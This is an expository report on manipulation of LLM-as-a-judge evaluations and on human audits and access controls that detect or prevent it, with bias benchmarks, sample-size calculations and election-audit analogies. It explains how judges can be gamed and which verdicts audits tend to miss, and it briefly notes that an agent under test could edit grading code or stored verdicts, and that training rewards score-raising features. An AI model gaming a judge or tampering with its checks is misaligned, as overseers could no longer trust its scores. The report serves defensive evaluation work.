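# Human audits and access controls as safeguards for automated evaluation: what they detect, what they prevent and what they cost

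## How automated judges work and where their verdicts can be manipulated

A model judge is a large language model that scores, ranks or approves the outputs of other systems, a practice researchers usually call LLM-as-a-judge. Developers use model judges to grade benchmark answers, provide feedback for training other models, and make decisions inside products, such as whether to send a drafted reply to a customer. Money and reputation depend on these judgments, so anyone who can manipulate them stands to gain. Two common safeguards are having people re-judge some of the model's decisions and limiting who may read or change the parts of the evaluation.

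### From one reply to a decision

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J receives n candidate texts and returns a result R, which can be a score for each text, a ranking, or a choice of the best. The judge assesses a single candidate on its own and compares two or more with each other. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for the context, meaning the instructions and examples that accompany the texts. The same text can receive a different result under different instructions.

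A hypothetical company buys customer-service replies in equal shares from 100 suppliers and grades them with a model judge. The judge issues 100,000 verdicts a day, 1,000 for each supplier. Each verdict is one decision, which can be a score, a preference between two texts, or a pass or fail.

Each verdict starts from an item, here a customer's question and one supplier's reply. The buyer's staff have written a rubric, which contains the judge's instructions and criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, want a rubric to be explicit and made up of criteria that an evaluator can verify one at a time, such as whether the reply gives the right refund deadline. Software puts the item and the rubric into a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, and sends it to a model that the buyer chose beforehand. The model, whose parameters stay fixed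 throughout, writes an assessment. Another piece of software extracts the score from that text, converts it to a common scale and may average several runs. Most people in the company see only the recorded score.

The last step is to act on the verdicts. A buyer can rank suppliers by averaging each one's scores over a month, and the ranking may decide who gets next month's orders. Public benchmarks rank models in the same way. A developer can also use the scores to train a model, which then learns to produce whatever scores well. A single verdict can also decide whether a reply is sent. If someone finds a fault in the verdicts, the buyer can recompute the ranking. But Chen and colleagues warn that a bias which enters training through a tainted rubric becomes part of the model's parameters, and replacing the rubric does not remove it.

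People used to do most of this grading, with some help from simple formulas. Two of the best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that an output shares with a reference text, which is quick but works badly when many different answers would be good. Human graders can handle such text, but they cannot read 100,000 replies a day at a price most buyers would pay, and they are too slow for a training run that needs thousands of scores before its next step. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, lists consistency as well as scale among the attractions of automated judges, since the same evaluation can run on every model.

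That consistency has limits. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) collects studies in which changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the documents changed the verdicts. NIST, the US standards institute, also described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice open for comment until March 2026.

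### Four places where someone can tilt the results

Suppose one of the 100 suppliers gets one point more than its replies deserve, on a ten-point scale, in each of its 1,000 daily verdicts. The supplier may climb from the middle of the table to the top, but the average over all 100,000 verdicts rises by only 0.01, which nobody watching that average would notice. The inflated scores can come from the text being judged, the rubric or prompt, the judge model, or the grading code and records.

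A supplier has to write its own replies to provide the service, so no rule can take away its chance to shape them to suit the judge instead of the customer. Doing so changes nothing in the buyer's systems, and the only trace is the replies themselves, if the buyer keeps them. Balog and colleagues describe a case from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, in which researchers built an entry specifically to do well under a publicly known automatic judge. It ranked 5th under that judge and 28th under human assessors. A model in training is in a similar position, except that nobody has to intend the manipulation, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including features of no use to anyone.

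The buyer's own staff, such as product managers and evaluation engineers, normally control the rubrics and prompts, and developers routinely refine them. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a scenario in which the editor has no access to the model's parameters and does not change the texts being judged. If the buyer keeps old versions of a document, comparing them will show what was edited. This may not help much, because a natural-looking edit can pass the usual validation and still change verdicts.

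The wording of a rubric can affect a judge's verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on rubric text alone, and these could predict the judges' outputs to some degree without seeing the responses. This may be partly because some criteria are easy and most responses meet them. It is harder to explain why the judges often kept the same decision when the researchers reversed the response or the criterion.

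The judge model usually belongs to an outside vendor, and the buyer's engineers choose which model and version to call. Anyone who retrains or replaces the judge can affect every later verdict. The change shows up as a new version name or, if the buyer runs the model on its own machines, a changed file. If the model is hosted, the buyer depends on the vendor to announce the change. Even switching between models of the same family can matter. Balog and colleagues had four Gemini models label search results as relevant or not, then measured their agreement with human assessors using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On one test collection, the two newer models scored 0.46, an older one 0.34, and the smallest about 0.

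Grading code is the software around the judge that runs tests, collects verdicts and computes results. Engineers and administrators can change it, and anyone with write access to the database can change the stored verdicts. If the system under test is a software agent running on the same machine, it may be able to change both. Version histories and access logs record these changes, as long as whoever made them cannot edit those records too. A buyer who stores both the scores and the judge's written assessments can also check whether they still match. If the code gives one supplier's good days extra weight in the monthly average, re-judging the verdicts would not reveal this, because each verdict is still correct.

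### Accidental bias and manipulation

Most of the evidence about unreliable judges concerns accidental errors. Al Masoud and colleagues searched for work on model judges and security, screened 863 publications and kept 45. Some of these treat judges as a defence or a measuring tool rather than as targets of attack.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a verdict can go wrong by accident. In a judgement error, the model misjudges quality because it lacks the knowledge or the reasoning, as when it misses that 7 is not the square root of 36. In a bias, the verdict changes with something irrelevant while the quality stays the same. An ideal verdict would depend only on quality, f(Q), but a real one is f(Q, Z, C), where Z stands for irrelevant features of the reply, such as its length or layout, and C for cues in the surrounding prompt.

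Manipulation is bias that someone, or the system under test, causes or exploits to change results. It may be indistinguishable from accidental bias in a single verdict, but the two differ over many verdicts because a manipulator can choose which ones to shift and when. An accidental preference for long replies consistently helps every supplier that writes them, so it will eventually show up in whatever verdicts people check. A manipulator can limit the shift to one supplier, to the weeks before contracts come up for renewal, or to the kinds of questions that reviewers seldom see. A good record of catching accidental bias is therefore weak evidence that the same checks would catch manipulation.

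A manipulator can exploit a judge's biases even when they are accidental. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe these biases as stable preferences for superficial features rather than random noise. A supplier can learn such preferences and tailor its writing to them.

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to measure how susceptible automated judges are to 12 types of bias. They started with pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. For stylistic biases, a language model rewrote both answers so that the worse one gained a feature, such as a confident tone, and the better one lost it, while the rest of the content stayed the same as far as possible. For other biases, the researchers swapped the order of the answers, added an identity cue to the better one, or inserted a cue into the prompt,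 such as a claim that most people favour the worse answer. A second, stronger model then removed altered pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better, leaving 4,504. The main measure, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Excluding verdicts that were already wrong keeps most ordinary errors out of the figure.

The table gives accuracy on the unaltered pairs and sensitivity rates for five judges, all in per cent.

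| Judge | Accuracy before the change | Sensitivity, all biases | Length | Attractive formatting | Claimed majority opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 83.9 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 11.8 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 15.1 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 12.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1 | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 43.6 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1 | 42.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 25.2 |

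The first three judges are strong by the standard of this test, but even they lose a tenth or more of their correct verdicts on average. The average understates the risk because a manipulator needs to exploit only a judge's greatest weakness. o4-mini is most vulnerable to length, which overturned almost a third of its correct verdicts, while added citations overturned 5.6%. A manipulator might also combine several features, and Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) note in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* that nobody yet knows how far such effects add up.

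The rates for the stronger judges should be read with some caution. After the changes, 384 of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's correct verdicts (10.2%) turned wrong, but 291 of its wrong ones turned right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to about 81.8%. Part of that 10.2% is probably instability in its verdicts. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 correct verdicts turned wrong and only 118 wrong ones turned right, and accuracy fell from 69.1% to about 47.6%. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better or worse.

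Two of the scoring models in the test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, were equally accurate on the unaltered pairs, at 83%, but their sensitivity rates were 23.3% and 11.4%, respectively. A buyer who only measures how often the judge agrees with people on ordinary replies would miss this difference.

Accidental bias in a judge can also look just like manipulation. Balog and colleagues put search results in the ideal order according to human relevance labels, then had model judges grade that ranking and others produced by language models. On a quality scale up to 1, the ideal ranking scored 0.89 by the human labels and the best language-model ranking scored 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the same two rankings scored 0.86 and 0.95, although nobody had tampered with anything. The researchers found no comparable favour for text that a language model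 had rewritten, so the effect may not carry over to the buyer's replies. Still, if the buyer finds that one supplier's scores are too high, that alone does not show whether anyone inflated them deliberately.

### Detecting and preventing

In a human audit, people re-judge a sample of verdicts and use the differences to decide whether to rely on the judge. In a well-planned audit, they decide beforehand how many verdicts to sample and how much disagreement will raise an alarm, then draw the sample at random. A spot check has no such plan. For example, a manager might read twenty replies and find them fine. Spot checks do turn up wrong verdicts now and then, but a clean result means little because nobody can work out what the check would have missed. Reviewers also choose what to read partly out of habit. According to Zhang and colleagues, they tend to review fluent or high-impact outputs and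 leave weaker, more ambiguous ones unread. Someone who knows this can manipulate only the verdicts that reviewers are likely to skip.

An access control is a technical or organisational rule on who may read, run or change part of the evaluation. A buyer might require a second person's approval for every rubric edit, or hide the judge's prompt from suppliers.

Human audits can detect manipulation, but only after the manipulated verdicts have counted, so they prevent it only when the risk of discovery deters someone. Access controls can prevent manipulation but not detect it. Locking a rubric does not show whether the verdicts are right, and a control that someone has quietly bypassed looks the same as one that worked. Such controls often come with logs, which help establish who changed what once something else has raised suspicion.

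The two safeguards also protect against manipulation in different places. Access controls cannot stop suppliers from submitting text, although hiding the rubric and the judge's identity makes it harder to tailor that text to them. An audit can catch a bad verdict whether the text or a rigged judge model caused it, because reviewers check the reply against the criteria. It can fail when someone has altered the rubric, because reviewers who work from the altered version apply the manipulator's criteria and agree with the judge. To catch the change, they need the criteria that the buyer originally approved.

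### The dispute over human review

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on human review. Some regard it as irreplaceable. Clarke and Dietz, whose argument Balog and colleagues take up, hold that a true gold standard has to come from human assessors, because only people can determine whether information is useful in the real world. Balog and colleagues want humans to validate model judges' results on a representative sample. They point to Microsoft's Bing, where language models have labelled search results since late 2022 and trained assessors regularly check the labels. The TREC entry that dropped from 5th place to 28th also supports this view, because human assessment exposed the gap.

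Others see human review as slow and unable to guarantee anything. Zhang and colleagues call human annotation expensive, hard to scale and limited to a small slice of the output. In a 2024 TREC study, which Balog and colleagues also report, people either corrected a model's suggested labels or judged what it had filtered beforehand. The researchers saw no obvious benefit over leaving the whole job to the model. Feuer and colleagues write that the field still lacks systems with strong guarantees, particularly against biases that are unknown or that an adversary has discovered. They propose a mathematical bound in place of human labels, but say it covers only measured biases, or unknown biases whose effect is no larger, and does not guarantee that the scores are accurate. They too advise keeping human oversight in the evaluation.

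Neither side's evidence quite fits the buyer's problem. The TREC entry lost its place after a competition's manual assessment, which is much more extensive than a review of a small sample of verdicts. The study that found no benefit from human help tested whether people improve an honest judge's labels, and Balog and colleagues regard it as preliminary even on that question. It did not test whether people would notice a manipulated judge. It is still unclear whether the buyer's reviewers, seeing only a fraction of 100,000 verdicts a day, would notice that 1,000 of them wrongly favour one supplier, and how long that would take.

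## How many verdicts people must check to notice manipulation

The simplest calculation assumes that reviewers never object to an unaltered verdict, so a single objection is enough to show that a verdict was altered. Let q be the share of verdicts that someone has altered, and s the probability that a reviewer recognises an altered verdict. Reviewers who check a random sample of n verdicts will detect at least one alteration with probability 1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ.

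In the running example, the favoured supplier receives 1,000 of the 100,000 daily verdicts, so the altered share, q, is 1%. If reviewers recognise every altered verdict (s = 1), the buyer needs 299 reviews for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If they recognise seven in ten (s = 0.7), it needs 427. The number of reviews needed, n, is about 3 divided by qs. The total number of verdicts hardly matters if the altered share stays at 1%, so 299 random reviews work as well for ten million verdicts as for 100,000. The manager who reads twenty randomly chosen replies has at most an 18% chance of coming across an altered verdict.

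For a few checks, a single mismatch justifies an investigation. For example, an auditor who compares stored scores with the judge's written assessments should find almost no mismatches in unaltered records. One disagreement isn't enough when auditors re-judge the quality of a reply, because competent people often disagree with a judge that nobody has tampered with.

### Disagreement with an honest judge

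*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested an automated grader that OpenAI trained to compare pieces of professional work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks. Experts in the relevant occupation compared the same pieces without labels showing who or what had made them, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Most of the grader's disagreement with the experts would therefore remain even if it were as good as a second expert.

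Baseline disagreement is how often human reviewers differ from an unmanipulated judge, and here it is 34%. In a sample of 299 honest verdicts, reviewers would object to about 102, so one objection proves nothing. (The 34% is not quite a count of disagreements. When one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner, Patwardhan and colleagues score it as half an agreement. The calculations below treat it as a plain share of verdicts.)

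The baseline rate of disagreement can be much lower when a question has a definite answer. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data-analysis tasks, people judged 450 cases again without seeing the automated judge's verdicts, and disagreed with it on 31, or 7%. The researchers had picked equal numbers of passes and fails, so the rate could differ for an ordinary mix of verdicts. People overturned 22 of the 225 passes, or nearly 10%, and 9 of the 225 fails. A buyer worried about inflated scores should compare its results with the rate for passes.

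*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), about a platform for analysing brain images, reports an even lower rate of disputed verdicts, 4%. Its researchers checked a random 20% of their scored results by hand, 272 in all, and confirmed 261. The other 11 were each off by one step of severity.

Since honest verdicts also produce disagreements, the auditor has to test whether the rate has risen above the baseline. Let p₀ be the baseline and p₁ the rate under manipulation. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% detection power, meaning an 80% chance of raising an alarm when manipulation of that size is present, the number of random reviews is approximately

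n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Detecting a rise from 34% to 39% takes 567 reviews. Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the rise.

The formula assumes that the reviews are independent and that the auditor knows the baseline exactly. If the auditor has to estimate the baseline from an earlier period, detecting the same five-point rise takes about 1,146 reviews in each of the two periods. The earlier period must also be free of manipulation, because if someone manipulated the judge from its first day, the baseline includes the manipulation and it never shows up as a rise.

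In the running example, even if reviewers disagree with every one of the favoured supplier's 1,000 verdicts, they would have disagreed with about 340 of them anyway, so the overall disagreement rate rises only from 34% to 34.66%. Detecting that increase takes about 32,000 random reviews, which is nearly a third of a day's verdicts and more than a hundred times the 299 from the simple calculation.

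### Sampling each supplier separately

The buyer can do far better by drawing eight verdicts from each supplier, instead of sampling the whole stream, and flagging any supplier for which reviewers disagree with all eight. If the judge is honest, this happens to a given supplier with probability 0.34⁸, or about 0.00018. The buyer runs the test 100 times, once per supplier, so it divides the 5% false-alarm level by 100 and allows each test a false-alarm probability of at most 0.0005. Eight verdicts per supplier meet that limit, but seven would just miss it, because the probability of seven disagreements out of seven is 0.00053. The whole audit takes 800 reviews, and the chance of any false alarm is about 1.8%.

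The table shows how much the number of verdicts people must check depends on the baseline. It uses the same error levels as above and assumes that reviewers disagree with every altered verdict.

| Baseline disagreement | Reviews to detect a five-point rise | Reviews to detect one favoured supplier in 100, sampling all verdicts together | The same, sampling each supplier separately |
|---|---|---|---|
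| 4% | 127 | about 2,800 | 300 |
| 7% | 193 | about 4,800 | 300 |
| 34% | 567 | about 32,000 | 800 |

That assumption is generous. If reviewers disagree with only seven in ten altered verdicts, the chance that they disagree with all eight, and so catch the favoured supplier, falls to 6%. The buyer could instead review 33 verdicts per supplier and raise an alarm at 21 or more disagreements. This keeps false alarms within the same limit and raises the chance of detection to 84%, but it takes 3,300 reviews.

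Even seven in ten may be optimistic when the inflation is a single point on a ten-point scale, since a reviewer who would have given a 6 may well let a 7 stand. Counting disagreements also ignores whether the judge scored too high or too low. It would be better for reviewers to give their own scores, so that the buyer can average the differences between the judge's scores and theirs. If these differences have a standard deviation of two points and the buyer knows their average for an honest judge, 69 reviews per supplier are enough to detect a one-point inflation with 80% power at the same strict false-alarm level. The total is 6,900 reviews, which is a lot of work but still much less than 32,000.

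A single baseline for all suppliers may also be wrong, and could cast suspicion on good suppliers simply because their replies are hard to grade. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts on outputs from capable OpenAI models. It agreed most on outputs from weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from an expert's. If the true baseline were 45% for every supplier and the buyer still assumed 34%, the chance of at least one false alarm in the eight-review audit would be about 15% instead of 1.8%.

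### Groups the auditor did not think to separate

Sampling by supplier works only if the manipulation favours a particular supplier. Suppose that a software firm sells a writing tool which produces 1% of every supplier's replies, and someone biases the judge towards the tool's style. The manipulation still alters 1,000 verdicts a day, but now only ten per supplier. The disagreement rate rises to 34.66% for every supplier, which increases the chance that the 800-review audit raises an alarm only from 1.8% to 2.1%.

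The buyer can test more groups by dividing each supplier's replies into 20 types of question. This makes 2,000 groups, so the buyer must divide the 5% level by 2,000. Ten disagreements out of ten meet that stricter limit, so each test needs only two more reviews than before, but the total rises to 20,000. The audit still fails if the favoured replies have something else in common. The buyer could also sort existing reviews in new ways afterwards. This requires no extra reading, but each new sorting adds tests and so raises the chance of a false alarm.

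*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how an overall figure can hide differences of this kind. Six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists under six kinds of prompt, and an automatic scorer marked whether each answer made an unsupported claim. The scorer's F₁, which combines false positives and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.916 over 288 responses. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one kind of prompt to 33.3% under another. The reference labels came from a language model, so these figures do not measure how well the scorer agrees with people.

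A ranking compares suppliers, so errors can distort it when they affect some suppliers more than others. For pass/fail verdicts, let b be the share of a supplier's replies that pass wrongly minus the share that fail wrongly. The measured gap between suppliers 1 and 2 then differs from the true gap by b₁ − b₂. An error that affects both equally cancels out, however large it is, but an error that affects only one changes the measured gap by its full amount. In Crayton's study, the gap between two kinds of prompt was 9.3 points when measured by the automatic scorer and 2.3 when measured by the reference model on the same cases.

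Differences in false-positive rates between prompt types are hard to establish with small samples. With 48 responses per prompt type, the rates ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, but even that spread was not statistically significant after Crayton corrected for multiple comparisons. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 292 responses without an unsupported claim per prompt type.

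Reviewing only suspicious verdicts saves effort and can turn up more failures, but it cannot show how common failures are. Under a neutral prompt, 67% of the responses that the scorer flagged in a sample of mostly difficult cases contained an unsupported claim, according to the reference model, compared with 96% in the balanced sample. An auditor can do both kinds of review but should keep the targeted cases out of the random sample, or at least weight them by their chance of selection.

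### Combining all the machine verdicts with a few human ones

The buyer can use human reviews to correct the judge's averages as well as to test the judge. Suppose the judge gives a supplier's replies an average score of 7.8 over a month. Reviewers re-score 100 randomly chosen replies, and their scores are on average 0.9 points lower than the judge's scores for the same replies. The corrected average is 6.9. If the differences between the reviewers' and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of two points, the 95% interval is about 0.4 points either way. This works even if the judge is badly biased, because the random sample measures the bias.

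Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews such a design needs. The judge rates all N items, and people rate a random subsample of n, so each item has a chance π = n/N of review. Let n∗ be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without any help from the judge. If σ² is the variance of the human ratings and ρ² the squared correlation between these ratings and the values predicted from the judge's, the design reaches the same precision when

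σ²/n∗ ≈ (1/N) [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) σ²(1 − ρ²)]

The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated all N items. The second is the uncertainty added by relying on the judge for the items people don't rate. It grows as the judge predicts people's ratings less accurately or as people rate a smaller share of the items.

If the target is n∗ = 200 and the judge has ρ² = 0.7, solving the equation with 2,000 machine verdicts gives 65 human reviews, which are as informative as 200 without the judge. More machine verdicts help very little after that, because n cannot fall below n∗(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however large N is. Even with all 100,000 of a day's verdicts, the buyer would still need 61 human reviews. If the judge's ratings are uncorrelated with people's, ρ² is zero and the buyer needs all 200.

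These savings are useful for estimating an average, but for a pass rate near 50%, an effective sample of 200 still gives a 95% interval of about seven percentage points either way. That is too wide to reveal a shift of two-thirds of a point.

Kim also shows how to divide the human work when the judge is better at some kinds of item than others. One example has 500 items of each of two kinds, with ρ² at 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The smallest design equivalent to 200 human ratings uses 94 reviews, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. A poor allocation uses 195, with 150 of the first and 45 of the second. But compared with reviewing both kinds at the same rate, the best allocation saved at most about 13% in Kim's comparisons. That saving may not justify the risk for a buyer who fears manipulation, because the design reviews the fewest items where the judge has been most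 reliable, and a manipulator who knows this can concentrate on those items.

The value of ρ² has to come from a pilot study, and if the pilot is too optimistic, the buyer will order too few reviews. Kim also treats human ratings as the gold standard and sets aside the problem of inconsistent reviewers, which is a substantial omission when experts agree 71% of the time.

Statisticians call a closely related group of methods prediction-powered inference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free Python package that applies these methods to a spreadsheet of judge scores and a smaller set of human ones. The package corrects averages and the usual tests for whether one system is better than another. It doesn't report corrected results when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when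 ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2.

The common alternative is to check that a judge agrees well with people and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo's simulations suggest that this is unsafe. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect. A plausible explanation is that a precise judge with a small bias produces too little random noise to hide the bias, which then looks like a real difference. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant but false result, even though the imagined researchers had combined several judges and had two people score a random subset.

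Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, deal with a slightly different decision, which is whether a system's failure rate is below a limit a. They use a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's true-positive rate t, the share of bad outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate f, the share of good outputs that it flags. At the limit, the judge should flag a share a′ = f + (t − f)a of all outputs. The system passes only if the judge flags fewer than

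c = a′ − 1.645 √(a′(1 − a′)/M + a²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/n₀)

where M is the number of machine verdicts, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of bad and good outputs among the human labels, and 1.645 again corresponds to a 5% risk of error.

Suppose a buyer will accept up to 25% bad replies, and its judge flags 90% of bad replies and 10% of good ones. If exactly 25% of replies were bad, the judge would flag 30% of all replies. With 10,000 machine verdicts and 100 human labels, 25 of them for bad replies, the supplier passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 25%. If the buyer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be about 29%, and fewer good suppliers would fail. Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for this loss from having to estimate the error rates. In this example, the 100 human labels account for about 98% of the variance used to set the threshold, so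 more machine verdicts would barely help.

All these methods produce a better average, or a better decision based on one. They do not identify which unreviewed verdicts are wrong, whether the errors are deliberate, or who is responsible if they are. The buyer also has to correct each supplier's average, because correcting only the overall average leaves the favoured supplier ranked first.

### When the judge changes midway

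Verdicts arrive every day, and an auditor will want to check the results as they come in. But repeating an ordinary statistical test raises the chance of a false alarm. If there is no manipulation, a buyer who runs one audit a month at a 5% false-alarm level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. The chance also rises when an auditor keeps testing a growing sample and stops when it looks bad.

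*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that permits such checking. Several cheap model judges rate each new item. The system then sets a probability of human review, which is higher for items where earlier reviews suggest that human labels are hard to predict, and uses it to decide at random whether a person reviews the item. Each human label is weighted by the inverse of that probability, so a label for an item that had a 10% chance of review counts ten times. After each item, the method updates an interval for the average human label. With at least 95% probability, the true average lies inside the interval at every step, so the auditor can stop at any time without losing the guarantee.

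The researchers tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. They measured how often a DeepSeek model agreed with the voters, which was about 62% of the time. To get an interval ten percentage points wide, the method needed about 870 human labels on average, against about 1,100 for the best alternative. Being free to stop at any time requires many more labels, though. An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance and looks only once needs about 362 for an interval of that width, by the textbook formula.

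In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, sending people the items on which the model judges disagreed did markedly worse than choosing items uniformly at random. Their own selection rule needed about 10% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

Random selection still protects an audit's result if someone alters the judge halfway through, as long as that person cannot predict or influence which items people will review. The method requires the auditor to know each item's probability of review, which must never be zero, but it does not require accurate judges. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the intervals remained valid when all the judges were biased in the same direction, when their errors were highly correlated, and when they all failed together on about 8% of items.

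Gao and colleagues also assume a population that does not change over time and human labels without noise, and these assumptions may fail too. Whether an altered judge breaks the first assumption in a way that matters depends on what the buyer is estimating. People's opinions of a supplier's replies do not depend on the judge, so the alteration should make an estimate of the replies' average human score less precise but not biased. If the buyer is estimating how often the judge agrees with people, however, the alteration changes the quantity being estimated. The interval then describes a mixture of the periods before and after the change, without a clear guarantee for either.

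Human labels collected before a judge is altered can be misleading. Suppose the buyer in the 25% example estimates the judge's error rates in January, and in February someone alters the judge so that it flags only half of all bad replies. A supplier with 35% bad replies now has a flag rate of about 24% and passes. To avoid this, the buyer has to keep having people review new random samples of replies for as long as it uses the judge, and compare their labels with the verdicts the judge actually issued.

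The required sample size also depends on how long the manipulation lasts. If a manipulator inflates a supplier's scores by one point for only the last three days of a month, the monthly average rises by 0.1 points, and detecting that takes about a hundred times as many reviews as detecting a full point. Auditing shorter periods avoids this dilution, but each period then needs its own sample.

### What election audits have that judge audits lack

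Election officials have a similar problem when machines count the votes, because someone may have tampered with the machines and people can check only some of the ballots. Their strongest tool is the risk-limiting audit. Under the definition in Stark (2023), such an audit never changes a correct outcome, and its chance of failing to correct a wrong one is no more than a stated risk limit.

In the most efficient version, officials draw individual ballots at random, read each by hand and compare it with the machine's record of the same ballot. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) describes each comparison as a discrepancy between −2 and 2. For instance, if the machine gave the winner a vote that belonged to the loser, it overstated the margin by two votes. A missing ballot counts as the worst case. Officials keep drawing ballots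 until a stopping rule lets them confirm the outcome. If that never happens, they count every ballot by hand.

*Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) recommends a first sample of about 10/m ballots for this kind of audit at a 1% risk limit, where m is the margin as a fraction of all ballots cast. A margin of 2% requires about 500 ballots and a margin of 0.2% about 5,000, whatever the size of the electorate. The sample grows if officials find errors. Officials would have had to inspect roughly 16,000 ballots to check the close finish between the last two candidates in Tasmania's 2016 Senate election, even at a 5% risk limit and with no errors.

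An audit that compares individual ballots needs to check far fewer of them than one that compares whole batches. For a presidential election in California, Stark estimates that about 70 ballots would be enough at a 5% risk limit if the reported results were accurate, compared with about 26,700 for a batch audit. A buyer of customer-service replies should likewise store every verdict with its reply, so that reviewers can check the verdicts one by one.

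The buyer can copy several other features. It can draw verdicts at random from a complete list, count a missing reply as a disagreement, and set its error limit and stopping rule in advance. It can also match the size of the audit to the decision at stake, as election officials do. If the leading supplier is far ahead of the second, a small inflation of its score cannot explain its lead, and a modest sample may be enough to confirm that it ranks first.

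The buyer has no independent record of the right answer. In a guide to these audits for the Carter Center, Fryklund lists paper ballots and a complete chain of custody as requirements. A paper ballot shows the voter's choice, and it exists before any machine counts it. The stored reply is good evidence of what the supplier wrote, but a reviewer has to decide what score it deserves, and a second reviewer may decide differently. The election rule of 10/m is based on the expectation that hand readings and machine records will almost always match. With disagreement on a third of the verdicts, such an audit would keep growing, and in a close contest it would probably end in a full count.

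A full count would not help the buyer much either. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) states that a method cannot limit risk without a built-in way to proceed to a full count. A full count of one day's verdicts would require 100,000 reviews, and the result would still depend on who the reviewers were. After an alarm about one supplier, however, the buyer could do a smaller full count by having people re-judge all 1,000 of that supplier's verdicts for a day, using the criteria it originally approved.

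The California proposal also includes full hand counts of randomly chosen contests, whether or not the audit has found errors. If the buyer picked one supplier at random each month and re-judged a full day of its verdicts, each supplier would have about an 11% chance of such a review within a year. These reviews would rarely catch a manipulation that lasts only a few days, but a supplier could still face one after passing the regular audit.

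## How reliably human reviewers recognise a wrong verdict

The number of verdicts people must check depends on s, the probability that a reviewer recognises an altered verdict, and s depends on how the buyer organises each review. Suppose a customer asks how to return a coat. The favoured supplier's reply is long and friendly and gives the right deadline, but leaves out that the customer pays the postage. Without interference, the judge would give it 6 out of 10, but someone has arranged for it to get 7.

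The buyer has to decide whether the reviewer sees the judge's score of 7, the judge's written assessment and the supplier's name. The buyer also has to decide how many minutes the reviewer gets and what happens if the reviewer answers 5. Review time varies widely between studies. The professionals in GDPval spent over an hour on a comparison, while participants in a fact-checking study in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) averaged 25 ratings an hour, or less than two and a half minutes each. In two minutes a reviewer can judge the reply's tone, but may not look up who pays the postage.

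### Reviewers who see the verdict first

Reviewers who are shown the judge's verdict may confirm it whatever the reply deserves, although seeing it makes their task easier than coming up with a score themselves. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call this the rubber-stamp effect in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a catalogue of ways model-based evaluation of search systems goes wrong. They write that assessors who see a model's answer first are more likely to agree with it, even when it is demonstrably wrong, and that tired assessors drift into passive agreement.

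The evidence for this comes largely from outside relevance labelling. The titles of the four works they cite concern distrust in AI, explanations in AI-advised decisions, ethical advice from AI, and what people think language models know, and none mentions relevance labels. In a later paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), Dietz cites the work on explanations again, along with *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), an experiment on criminal cases by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues.

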